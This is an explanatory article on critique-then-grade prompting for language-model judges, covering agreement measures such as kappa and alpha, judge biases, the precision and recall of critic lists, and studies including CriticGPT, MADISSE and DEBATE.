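# Critique-then-grade prompting: whether a critic makes language-model judges of AI-generated text more reliable

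## Grading text with a language model, and measuring agreement with people

Critique-then-grade prompting uses a language model to grade text in two steps. In one call, the model acts as a critic and lists the problems in the text. In another, it acts as a grader, reading the same text, using the list as a checklist, and giving a score or a verdict. The method is meant for open-ended writing that has no answer key, such as essays, summaries and chatbot answers. Giving the grader specific faults to look for is intended to bring its grade closer to the one a careful human reader would give.

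Researchers call any language model that evaluates text a judge, whether or not a critic helps it. Judges offer an alternative to two older methods, human graders and word-overlap formulas. Human graders understand what they read, but they are expensive, hard to find in large numbers and not always consistent (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2024). Formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE cost almost nothing, but they count the words that a text shares with a reference answer, and a good reply to an open question may share very few. In *USR* (2020), Mehri and Eskenazi answered every turn in Topical-Chat, a collection of some 11,000 conversations between people, with the same string of the ten most common tokens in the data (a full stop, "i", "the" and so on). This meaningless string scored 3.6 points higher on word overlap than a dialogue model trained for the task.

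Mehri and Eskenazi also collected human ratings of 360 Topical-Chat replies. Three dialogue researchers rated each reply for six qualities, including naturalness, interest and overall quality, and these ratings have become a standard test for judges. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues collected equivalent ratings for summaries in *SummEval* (2020). Three experts and five crowd workers scored each of 1,600 machine-written news summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) estimates that ChatGPT could score the whole set for about $3.20 at the time, and that human rating would cost 10 to 20 times as much.

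In single-answer scoring, a judge gives one text a number, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers to the same question or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tried both formats on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on writing, maths, coding and five other categories. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes between the answers of six models. Pairwise comparison picks up small differences that separate scores miss, and Gu and colleagues cite work in which it agrees more closely with human opinion. But ten systems make 45 pairs and fifty make 1,225, so it gets expensive. Scoring scales better, though the scores tend to change from one judge model to another.

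Language-model judges have known biases. Position bias is a tendency to pick the answer in a particular slot, usually the first. In 2023, GPT-4 gave the same verdict on two very similar answers only 65% of the time when their order was swapped. Length bias is a preference for longer answers, even when the extra text is padding. When Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with rephrased copies of their own lists, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%. A lenient judge separates good texts from bad about as finely as people do but marks everything too high. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this fault from inconsistency. Judges may also prefer their own style. GPT-4's answers had a 10% higher win rate when GPT-4 was the judge than when people voted, although Zheng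 and colleagues thought their data too limited to settle the matter.

Newer models have less position and length bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead them. The MiniMax model that judged best on another of the paper's datasets still changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

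### Where the criticism enters

In the basic pipeline, the critic receives the text, the task the writer was given, and usually a rubric, which sets out the criteria for good and bad work and the weight of each. It returns a critique, ideally a list of separate problems, each specific enough to check. The grader then receives the text, the rubric and the critique, and it alone assigns a score. An adversarial critic is told to find as much fault as it can, while a neutral critic is only told to comment.

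In the essay-scoring system in *MADRAG* (2026), for example, a Skeptic must find weaknesses in the essay on one trait of the rubric and support them with excerpts. It may not mention anything positive or assign a score. An Advocate makes the opposite case, and a separate Judge assigns the score. Only the Judge sees sample essays for each possible score, so that the samples cannot influence the arguments.

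People often confuse critique-then-grade prompting with a different method, used by the DEBATE system, in which a model scores the text, a critic attacks the score, and the model scores again. A critic told to disagree will argue against a sound score as readily as a bad one. The model also starts its revision from the old score instead of from the text.

In full debate, an agent also replies to another's argument. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026), the Skeptic reads both the essay and the Advocate's argument, then responds to that argument. MADRAG has "debate" in its title, but its Advocate and Skeptic each receive only the essay and the trait, so it is critique-first grading with an added defence of the essay.

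The distinction matters because a gain from debate is weak evidence of what a critic would do alone. In *ChatEval* (2023), ChatGPT reached 53.8% accuracy both as a single judge and as several judges with identical roles, and 60% only when the judges had different roles. Yang and colleagues let pairs of judges exchange up to three rounds of rebuttals on LLMBar. When a very small model argued with a strong one, accuracy rose by 29 to 32 points between the opening round and the final decision. For two strong models, or two from one family, it rose by between half a point and 5 points. Yang and colleagues decline to credit the debate itself for the gains. The most obvious explanation is that the weak judge adopted the strong one's answer, but even that is uncertain because the software counted any unreadable opening verdict as a vote for answer A and did not record how often this happened.

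### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the answer that people picked. It needs to be compared with random guessing, which gets 50% right with two options and 33% if a tie is allowed.

Cohen's kappa builds the baseline in. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement between two raters and *p*ₑ for the agreement that their habits would produce by luck,

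κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Suppose a judge and a person agree on 80% of pairs, and each picks answer A 60% of the time. By chance, both would pick A in 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of cases and both would pick B in 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so *p*ₑ is 0.52. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.58. If each had picked A 90% of the time, *p*ₑ would be 0.82, and the same 80% agreement would be slightly worse than chance.

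Krippendorff's alpha similarly measures agreement among a whole panel of raters. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with ordered scales, where a 4 is closer to a 5 than a 1 is.

Two further measures depend only on the order of the scores. Spearman's correlation compares the ranks that two raters give to the same texts. Kendall's tau is the share of text pairs that the raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order, so it is 0.6 when they agree on 80% of the pairs and there are no ties. Neither measure can detect leniency, because a judge that scores every text one point higher than people do has a perfect correlation with them even though it never gives the same grade.

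A measure can also be good enough to rank systems and still be unreliable about any one text. The automatic measure that Mehri and Eskenazi proposed had a Spearman correlation of 0.42 with people's ratings of single Topical-Chat replies. When they averaged the scores for each system and ranked the handful of systems, the correlation was 1.0.

Macro-F1 suits verdicts in categories, such as pass and fail. It is the unweighted average of each category's F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For "fail", precision is the share of the judge's fail verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of real fails that the judge marks as fails. If 90 of 100 essays deserve a pass and the judge passes all 100, its accuracy is 90% but its macro-F1 is 0.47, because its F1 for "fail" is 0.

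All of these can measure agreement with people, which is different from consistency. A judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict when the order, the wording or the run changes. A judge that gives every essay a 3 is perfectly consistent, even if people would grade the essays differently. Zheng and colleagues put three worked examples in GPT-4's prompt, which raised its consistency when the order of the answers was swapped from 65% to 77.5%, but they warned that its accuracy might not have risen.

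A grader's ability to judge correctness has to be tested separately, on questions with known answers. In a small test on ten maths questions, with the answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve on its own. When the prompt included GPT-4's own solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20. The text in a grader's prompt can therefore make its verdict better or worse, and in critique-then-grade prompting that text includes the critique.

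*RewardBench* (2024) tests something close to correctness. It was made for reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. It pairs a better response with a worse one, such as working code with a buggy version of the same code, across chat, trickier chat, safety and reasoning. The set has 2,985 prompts, and its makers checked the preference labels by hand, according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor that mostly sets one right answer among three wrong ones, so guessing earns 25%. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original. A high score on either benchmark means that a judge finds the better answer as the benchmark's makers defined it, but is weaker evidence that ordinary readers would agree.

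### When people disagree

Human readers also often disagree with each other. The three SummEval experts began with an alpha of 0.41, lower than the crowd workers' 0.49. Alpha rose to 0.71 after the experts reviewed the scores on which they differed most, with their colleagues' marks in view. Part of the agreement that model judges now have to match therefore comes from experts reviewing their scores after seeing each other's. The experts' average scores had almost no correlation with the crowd's, so a judge that closely matches one group will not match the other. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) reports near-zero agreement in an earlier attempt to use the same four criteria.

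Some of the disagreement between raters comes from carelessness, and some from different standards. On Topical-Chat, one rater's overall marks followed how natural the reply was, while another's depended more on whether the reply used the fact it was supposed to use. People also contradict themselves, and work on the SAGE benchmark has measured this.

On MT-Bench, people agreed with each other on 81% of first-turn votes, excluding ties, and GPT-4 agreed with people on 85%. With ties included, the figures were 63% and 66%. Zheng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 matched human judgement, but agreement depended on which models were compared. It rose from about 70% when two models were close in quality to nearly 100% when they were far apart, so a test set with many lopsided pairs will make any judge look more reliable.

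A judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other, because individual raters have quirks and a judge that tracks the majority avoids some of them. Human agreement limits how much a judge's agreement score can mean, but it is only a loose ceiling on the score itself. Yang and colleagues found that the best judge scored above the human figure on one dataset (a kappa of 0.62 against 0.56) and well below it on another (0.75 against 0.92).

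Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison into a formal test of whether a judge may replace a human rater. It needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 texts. Set one rater aside. For each text, check how well the judge's label fits those of the remaining raters, and how well the absent rater's label fits them. Let ρ_judge be the share of texts on which the judge does at least as well as the absent rater, and ρ_human the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge (a draw counts for both). The judge beats that rater if

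ρ_judge > ρ_human − ε

by a statistically significant margin, where ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost: 0.2 against experts, 0.1 against crowd workers. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests at once. A judge that beats at least half of them passes.

The test covered six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. Without worked examples in the prompt, none passed on MT-Bench or SummEval. GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of the MT-Bench comparisons but beat none of the three experts. With four worked examples, two models passed on SummEval. Asking the judge to reason in writing before answering worsened results in 45% of cases, which raises doubts about any method that relies on writing before grading.

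To compare judges, Calderon and colleagues average ρ_judge over all raters. On SummEval, this ranked Mistral-7B above GPT-4o, even though Mistral-7B's scores had a correlation of 0.12 with human scores, against 0.54 for GPT-4o. They attribute this partly to unbalanced labels. Most SummEval summaries score close to 5 for consistency and fluency, so a judge can do well by giving everything high marks.

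*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the same people rate every text. It draws three human labels for each text and replaces one with the judge's. The judge passes if the panel's disagreement (one minus alpha) grows by no more than a tenth. On SummEval the human panel's alpha was 0.60, so a judge could lower it to 0.56 and still pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.65, while the small Llama 3.1 8B lowered it to 0.28. Across 201 combinations of judge and dataset, judges passed in 35% with a standard prompt and in 47% with whichever prompt suited them best.

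Passing the test means little when people barely agree with each other, because the test becomes more lenient as their disagreement grows. In simulations, a judge that labelled at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2, which is the case for most of their datasets in which people choose between AI outputs.

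## The critic: asking for problems and measuring the quality of the list

The critic's prompt should contain the text, the task, the rubric and any documents that the text draws on. Without the task, the critic cannot detect that a well-written answer addresses the wrong question. Without the rubric, it can only apply its own criteria. Without the source documents, it can find clumsy writing or contradictions in a summary, but not places where the summary misreports the article.

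A critic that lacks the source may still produce a plausible critique. Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, had models critique photographs from 1,227 posts on an online forum. When the models received only the title and description, their critiques were about as similar to those of human members, on automatic measures, as when they also saw the photograph. But better access to the material improves the list. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer at OpenAI. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run the code than when it saw only the changed lines.

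Each problem on the critic's list should have a quotation or location, a statement of what is wrong and why, and a severity rating. The quotation lets the grader find the passage and check the claim. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) used a similar format for reviews of scientific papers. Every criticism had a main claim, followed by quotations from the paper, its code or outside literature, with a comment on each.

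The list also needs a rule for what counts as one problem, because a critic that describes one fault in three ways makes the text look worse than it is. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) has a workable rule for splitting up peer reviews. It counts as one problem whatever the reviewed paper's authors could answer with one fix or one reply. A cause and its consequence count as one problem, and so do restatements of the same fault.

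A short prompt for a critic might read:

> You will receive a writing task, a text written in response, the source documents and a rubric. Compare the text with the sources and list its problems. For each one, quote the passage, or name what is missing. Say what is wrong, cite the source passage or rubric line that shows it, and label the problem major or minor using the rubric's definitions. List each problem once. Leave out anything the rubric does not penalise. If you find no problems, write "No problems found". Do not praise, rewrite or score the text.

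### Choices in the prompt

This prompt leaves the critic free to look for any problem. The alternative is to have it check the text against the rubric one criterion at a time. Some direction seems to help. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment with 13 papers, each containing one deliberate error. GPT-4 struggled to find the errors when told to review the paper, and did better when told to look for errors. But a critic that goes criterion by criterion may find something to say under every one. The models that Ghiasvand and colleagues tested commented on nearly every aspect of a photograph, while people picked out a few. The models did so even when the prompt listed no aspects and limited them to the length of a human comment.

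Requiring a set number of problems has a similar effect, because a critic that must list five will usually list five, however good the text is. Kim and colleagues instead set a maximum of five, and their AI reviewers returned 4.2 on average. Explicitly allowing the critic to report nothing matters most for good texts, since any problem reported in a faultless text is a false alarm. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their critic of video captions a fixed sentence to return when a caption needed no edits.

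Running the critic several times and merging the lists catches more problems, but fewer than independent passes would, because the passes tend to find the same ones. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one AI reviewer made about 27% of the criticisms that a human reviewer made, and three different models together made 46%. Three independent reviewers with the same hit rate would have made 1 − 0.73³, or about 61%. Passes of a single model probably overlap even more than those of different models. The merged list also includes the false alarms from every pass.

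### A worked example

Suppose a newspaper reports that a city ran free weekend buses for six months at a cost of £400,000. Passenger numbers rose 9% in the first month and 12% over the whole trial. Councillors will vote in September on whether to continue. The article quotes the transport chief, Helen Marsden, who calls the results encouraging, and ends with a line on the history of the bus company. A language model writes this summary:

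> The city council has voted to make free weekend buses permanent after a six-month trial. Passenger numbers rose 12% during the trial, which cost £400,000. Transport chief Helen Marsdon called the results encouraging. The trial lasted six months.

The rubric treats a false statement about the main event as major, and treats spelling and repetition as minor. It lets the writer omit background. The critic returns five problems:

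| Problem reported | Critic's label | Correct assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The council has not voted yet; the vote is in September | Major | Real and major |
| The transport chief's name is Marsden, not Marsdon | Minor | Real and minor |
| The last sentence repeats the length of the trial | Minor | Real and minor |
| Passenger numbers rose 9%, not 12% | Major | False alarm: 9% is the figure for the first month |
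| The summary leaves out the history of the bus company | Major | False alarm: the rubric does not ask for background |

Precision and recall, applied here to single problems instead of verdicts, measure the quality of such a list:

precision = real problems reported / all problems reported

recall = real problems reported / all real problems in the text

Here, precision is 3/5, or 60%. The summary has no other faults, so recall is 3/3, or 100%. The severity labels are less reliable than the list, because only one of the three problems marked major is real. A grader that accepted the critic's labels would count three major errors in the summary.

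### Why longer lists are less precise

A text has a limited number of real problems, and a critic tends to report the obvious ones first. Let *p*ₖ be the chance that the *k*th problem on the list is real, and suppose the text has *R* real problems. A list of *n* problems with no duplicates has an expected precision of (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ)/*n* and an expected recall of (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ)/*R*. Adding a problem never lowers expected recall, but it lowers expected precision if its chance of being real is below the average for the problems already listed.

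Suppose a text has four real faults, and the problems a critic lists have, in order, a 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 chance of being real. If the critic stops after three problems, its expected precision is 77% and its expected recall is 58%. If it lists all six, expected precision falls to 50% and expected recall rises to 75%.

Xi and colleagues measured the gain in recall from listing more candidate errors, using 713 research papers, each with one planted error that undermined a central claim. GPT-5, the best of five models from 2025, included the error among its top three candidates in 19% of papers and among its top ten in 39%. The longer list roughly doubled the hit rate but added seven candidates to check per paper.

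How long the list should be depends on what mistakes cost. Trębacz and colleagues weigh the benefit of a correct finding against the cost of checking it and the damage from a false alarm. If *P* is the chance that a finding is correct, *S* the cost it saves when correct, *V* the cost of checking and *F* the damage when it is wrong, the finding is worth reporting when *PS* − *V* − (1 − *P*)*F* is positive, which means

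*P* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

With *V* = 1 and *F* = 3, a serious fault with *S* = 17 is worth reporting if it has more than a 20% chance of being real, while a trivial one with *S* = 2 needs more than 80%. OpenAI tuned its code reviewer for precision, because programmers ignore a tool that wastes their time, but accepts over-sensitive checks when training models. Wasted time matters less when the critique goes to a grader, so in critique-then-grade prompting a false alarm does harm mainly by distorting the grade.

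### Measuring precision and recall

Both measures need someone to decide which problems are real, and recall also needs a complete list of them. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) automated the whole procedure with GPT-4 in *The Critique of Critique*. GPT-4 wrote a reference answer and a reference critique, and split critiques into their smallest separate statements. Precision was the share of the critic's statements that were true, and recall was the share of the reference statements that the critic covered. GPT-4's decisions on single statements matched human labels 85% to 89% of the time, about as often as another person's did. But recall measured this way only covers faults that GPT-4 can find, and a true statement counts towards precision even if it describes nothing worth correcting.

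*CriticBench* (2024) uses the same two terms to score the critic's overall verdict of right or wrong, so a critic can score well while giving the wrong reasons.

Planting errors in a text makes it possible to measure a critic's recall but helps little in measuring its precision. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) explains that a comment on an unaltered passage may be invented or may identify a real fault in the original text. Language models planted the errors in that benchmark, and they may favour the kinds of errors that other language models notice.

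Comparing the critic's list with a human one has the opposite problem, because people miss things and a valid criticism can then be counted as an error. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), which presents a system that looks for unstated limitations in papers, examined 100 of the system's outputs that matched nothing on the reference list. It judged 67 valid, 40 of them merely more specific than the reference, and only 13 plainly incorrect. The system's developers made these judgments themselves, but Kim and colleagues found something similar with independent experts. About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, and the experts rated 82% of those correct.

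### Early critics: summaries and code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tested critics as an aid to human readers. They trained models on human-written critiques of short summaries, each of which answered a question about a passage. People then looked for faults in summaries, either unaided or with up to eight critiques from the model. The model generated these critiques at different levels of randomness, and software removed duplicates and put the most promising first. The critic had to produce a criticism even when a summary was perfect, and a separate score estimated whether the summary had any faults.

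People found about 50% more faults with the model's help, though most of the extra ones were minor. To check whether the extra faults were real, Saunders and colleagues had some writers deliberately plant a hard-to-spot flaw in a summary. Readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers accepted 71% of assisted readers' criticisms as valid, compared with 73% of unassisted readers' criticisms. Help therefore raised recall with almost no loss of precision, but precision was measured after people had chosen which of the model's suggestions to use.

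The critiques also changed the grades. On summaries written by the model, readers reported faults in 54% of cases without critiques and 78% with them, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Nobody established the right ratings, so the lower ones may have been more accurate or merely harsher. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could detect flawed answers without being able to describe the flaws, which is a reason not to treat a short list of problems as proof that a text is good.

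McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied critiques of computer code. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4-family model that read a question and an answer and returned quoted passages from the answer with comments. To get code with known bugs, OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle ones into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in review. The programmers also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI then trained CriticGPT on the programmers' ratings of critiques.

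CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it also reported more trivial complaints and bugs that didn't exist than people did. McAleese and colleagues thought people caught fewer bugs mainly because their reviews were shorter. Throughout the project, critiques with more claims were more likely to include the bug.

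They built a search procedure to control this trade-off. The software forces the model to begin a new quoted passage, samples four continuations, keeps the two that a scoring model rates highest, and repeats this for four rounds. From the 28 resulting critiques, it picks the one with the highest value of

*r* + λ*n*,

where *r* is the quality score, *n* is the number of quoted passages, and λ is a bonus for length. Four values of λ gave critiques with about two, three, four and five quoted passages. The higher values gave more complete critiques with more spurious claims. McAleese and colleagues used four passages by default but did not know which setting would lead to the best human ratings.

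Teams that paired people with CriticGPT did better than any of these settings. Reviewers started from the model's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and less often added any. Their critiques were about as complete as the model's, much more complete than those of people working alone, and contained fewer invented problems than the model's.

Two further experiments came closer to grading. In the first, CriticGPT looked for problems in ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases found that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating of 6% of answers first rated flawless. The comparison overstates the critic's effect, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported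 a problem, and some reviewers may have been too ready to believe it.

In the other experiment, reviewers saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference, because the bugs were too hard for it to find. A critic that does well on planted bugs may therefore add little to the verdict when the reader most needs help.

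### Later evaluations

Newer critics still trade recall against precision. Trębacz and colleagues shifted this balance in OpenAI's code reviewer just by asking it to share as many findings as possible instead of only the most critical and certain problems. *MMPCBench* (2026) tests whether models notice flawed questions and images, and the models that caught more flaws could also raise more false alarms on valid inputs. Training can also shift the balance. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), Xu, Lan and colleagues trained a critic on maths, which raised the share of wrong answers it caught from 11% to 43% but lowered the share of right answers it accepted from 99% to 90%.

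A better critic can still find more real flaws than a worse one while inventing fewer. *PRISM* (2026) compares automatic reviewers of research papers with human ones. A system called Reviewer2 found 64% of critical flaws and 47% of minor ones, while human reviewers found 31% and 25%. About 3.6% of the flaws Reviewer2 reported were invented, compared with 16.2% for another system, CycleReviewer.

In the most detailed human check of individual criticisms, by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They rated 86% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, 84% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 82% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst. When criticisms also had to be significant and well supported, GPT-5.2 moved ahead of the best human reviewer,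 60% to 48%. Critique precision therefore depends heavily on whether a correct but trivial complaint counts as a real problem, so the rubric has to specify this.

Severity is harder to judge than correctness. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time, but agreed on its significance, rated on a three-level scale, only 60% of the time. The AI reviewers also tended to exaggerate minor issues, one of three weaknesses behind most of their incorrect criticisms. In *PRISM*, every invented flaw was minor. Critics may more often overstate the severity of an accurate or harmless observation, as in the complaint about the bus company's history, than invent a serious flaw.

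### Damaging critiques on purpose

Cen and colleagues tested which qualities of a critique matter by removing them one at a time. A model drafted captions for short videos, trained annotators wrote critiques saying what was wrong and how to fix it, and the model revised the captions. Language models then made some of the human critiques inaccurate by adding a false point or replacing a true one, some incomplete by deleting a correction, and some unconstructive by keeping the complaint but removing the fix. The last change turned "The man is wearing black, not white" into "the man is not wearing white", for example.

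Cen and colleagues trained a model on each version and tested it on three tasks: writing captions, writing critiques, and choosing the better of two captions, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. They scored the captions and critiques from 0 to 100 by word overlap with human-approved versions.

| Critiques in the training data | Better caption chosen | Captions | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
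| Intact | 89.8% | 18.2 | 41.7 |
| Fix removed | 67.2% | 13.4 | 32.9 |
| Correction deleted | 56.6% | 12.5 | 28.7 |
| False point added or substituted | 47.1% | 12.1 | 21.9 |

False points did the most harm on every task, which suggests that precision deserves at least as much attention as recall. But the three kinds of damage to the critiques differed in size. Deleting a critique's only correction meant replacing the critique with a statement that the caption needed no edits, so some of the "incomplete" critiques were also false.

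The annotators wrote these critiques to guide revision, and the experiment measured what models learned from them. No grader read a damaged critique before giving a score. A fix is probably less important to a grader than to a writer, although a fix such as "the vote is in September" is easier to check against an article than "the vote is wrong". The effect of a false point on a grade would depend on whether the grader checks it.

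## What changes when the critic is told to attack

There are two arguments for making a critic adversarial. One is that language-model judges grade too leniently, so a hostile critic would lower their grades to match the ones people would give. The other is that a model told to argue that a text is faulty may find real errors that it misses when asked for an open-minded assessment.

### Are judges too lenient?

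Language-model judges are sometimes too lenient. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), five models and a group of human experts scored 302 answers on a rubric made up mostly of faults. Four of the models gave higher marks than the experts, which on such a rubric means they overlooked errors. The fifth, GPT-5.4, was about one percentage point stricter than the experts.

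Other judges are too strict. *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had six models score Korean essays and SummEval summaries from 1 to 5. The models gave the essays an average of 3.35, compared with 3.49 from people, and the summaries 3.94, compared with 4.29 from people (the prompt for the summaries asked for a strict evaluator). The same model can also be lenient on one task and harsh on another. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on the MT-Bench benchmark and one of the harshest on MindEval. Better models may be stricter on average. Among the 12 models in *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), those whose answers ranked higher tended to give lower marks, though this doesn't show that the lower marks were more accurate.

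*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how much 12 models differed in severity when grading 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on a scale of 0 to 1,000, yet all 12 correlated similarly with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. An instruction to be harsh would bring some of these judges closer to human scores and push others further away. Leniency also has a simpler remedy than a critic. Sunkavalli found that comparing a judge's scores with human scores on 30 to 100 essays, and adjusting for the difference, removed most of the error that such an adjustment can remove. The better reason to use an adversarial critic is therefore that it may find errors.

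### Making a model argue that a summary is wrong

Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, noticed that models that missed an error in a summary could still explain it correctly when told that the summary was unfaithful to its source. Their system, MADISSE, relies on this. Four copies of a model receive the document, the summary, a list of guidelines and a chat history in which two of them have already called the summary faithful and the other two unfaithful. The software assigns these opening views at random. Each copy then gives a verdict with reasons, reads the others' arguments and may change its mind. The debate ends when all four agree. If they still disagree after three rounds, several adjudicators read the final arguments and vote.

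Koupaee and colleagues tested the system on summaries of meetings (MeetingBank), interviews (MediaSum) and news (CNN and XSum), using Llama 3 70B. They measured balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. It is the average of the share of faulty summaries the system caught and the share of sound summaries it accepted.

| Summaries | Single judge | Debate without assigned views | Debate with opposing views |
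|---|---|---|---|
| MeetingBank | 68.2% | 69.1% | 75.1% |
| MediaSum | 56.2% | 63.1% | 66.6% |
| CNN | 60.2% | 60.3% | 66.9% |
| XSum | 68.1% | 70.2% | 75.1% |

The last two columns differ only in the assigned views, which added between 3.5 and 6.6 points. The size of the gain is uncertain on the two news sets, because error rates elsewhere in Koupaee and colleagues' paper imply 69.6% on CNN and 71.9% on XSum.

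On MeetingBank, the debate without assigned views missed 58% of the faulty summaries and wrongly rejected 4% of the sound ones. With assigned views, it missed 27% and wrongly rejected 25%. Assigning views may have made the judges better at telling good summaries from bad, or it may only have made them more likely to reject any summary. A judge that rejects almost nothing can gain balanced accuracy by rejecting more, even if its ability to tell good from bad stays the same. Koupaee and colleagues did not compare MADISSE with a single judge told to reject doubtful summaries, a comparison that could have separated the two explanations.

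Changing the mix of opening views changed the errors. On MediaSum, with three debates running in parallel, two agents on each side missed 45% of faulty summaries and rejected 14% of sound ones. Adding a third agent to the "unfaithful" side changed these rates to 37% and 23%, while adding one to the "faithful" side instead changed them to 72% and 4%. With the much smaller Llama 3 8B, a single MADISSE debate missed 45% of faulty summaries, compared with 86% for a single judge, but it rejected 37% of sound ones, up from 3%, which offset most of the gain.

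Some of the false alarms were debatable. Linguists judged 131 of 770 sentences from the MeetingBank summaries to be ambiguous, and excluding those cut the debate's false-alarm rate on single sentences from 14% to 7%. Pooling the votes of three parallel debates halved false alarms on full MeetingBank summaries while misses rose only from 27% to 30%, but that improvement came from voting rather than from a more hostile argument.

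### DEBATE: a critic that attacks the score

*DEBATE* (Kim, Kim and Yoon, 2024) tests the adversarial instruction most directly. Its system has three agents. The Scorer grades a text on one criterion and explains the grade. The Critic acts as a devil's advocate, with the instruction to "criticize the score as much as possible". The Commander passes messages between them and keeps a record, because the other two do not remember earlier exchanges. The Scorer revises its grade after each criticism. The loop ends when the Critic replies "NO ISSUE" or after a set number of rounds, in which case the Scorer's latest grade stands.

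Kim, Kim and Yoon ran the same system with a neutral Critic, which only had to say whether the score was accurate. They also ran G-Eval, a widely used method in which a single model grades a text using written criteria and evaluation steps. The table gives the average Spearman correlation with human ratings.

| Model and test set | G-Eval | Neutral critic | Adversarial critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, SummEval | 0.533 | 0.507 | 0.597 |
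| GPT-3.5, SummEval | 0.387 | 0.350 | 0.472 |
| GPT-4, Topical-Chat | 0.623 | 0.649 | 0.729 |
| GPT-3.5, Topical-Chat | 0.394 | 0.363 | 0.452 |

The adversarial critic beat the neutral one in all four rows, by 0.08 to 0.12. Luck is unlikely to explain this, because each SummEval correlation is an average over 100 articles with 16 summaries apiece, which gives it a standard error of very roughly 0.02. But the neutral critic did worse than no critic in three of the four rows, which accounts for part of the adversarial critic's lead. With GPT-4 on SummEval, the adversarial critic's gain is 0.090 over the neutral critic but 0.064 over G-Eval, which has no critic. The G-Eval figures are less certain, since Kim, Kim and Yoon ran the method themselves and could not reproduce its published performance. They blame missing prompts, unclear instructions for reading the scores, and changes to the GPT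 models.

The gain varied by criterion. With GPT-4 on SummEval, the adversarial instruction added 0.12 for coherence, 0.13 for fluency and 0.09 for relevance, but less than 0.02 for consistency with the article. One would expect a critic to help most with consistency, because there it can point to a definite error in the text. With GPT-3.5, however, the instruction added 0.16 for consistency.

Kim, Kim and Yoon varied the design in three further experiments, all with GPT-4 on SummEval. In one, they wrote four versions of the Critic, from neutral through weakly and moderately negative to the full devil's advocate, and agreement with people improved as the criticism became harsher. In another, agreement rose with the maximum number of rounds up to four and fell slightly at five. They published both results only as charts. In the third, a longer, more elaborate devil's-advocate prompt made almost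 no difference (0.601 against 0.597), so the exact wording of the attack may not matter much.

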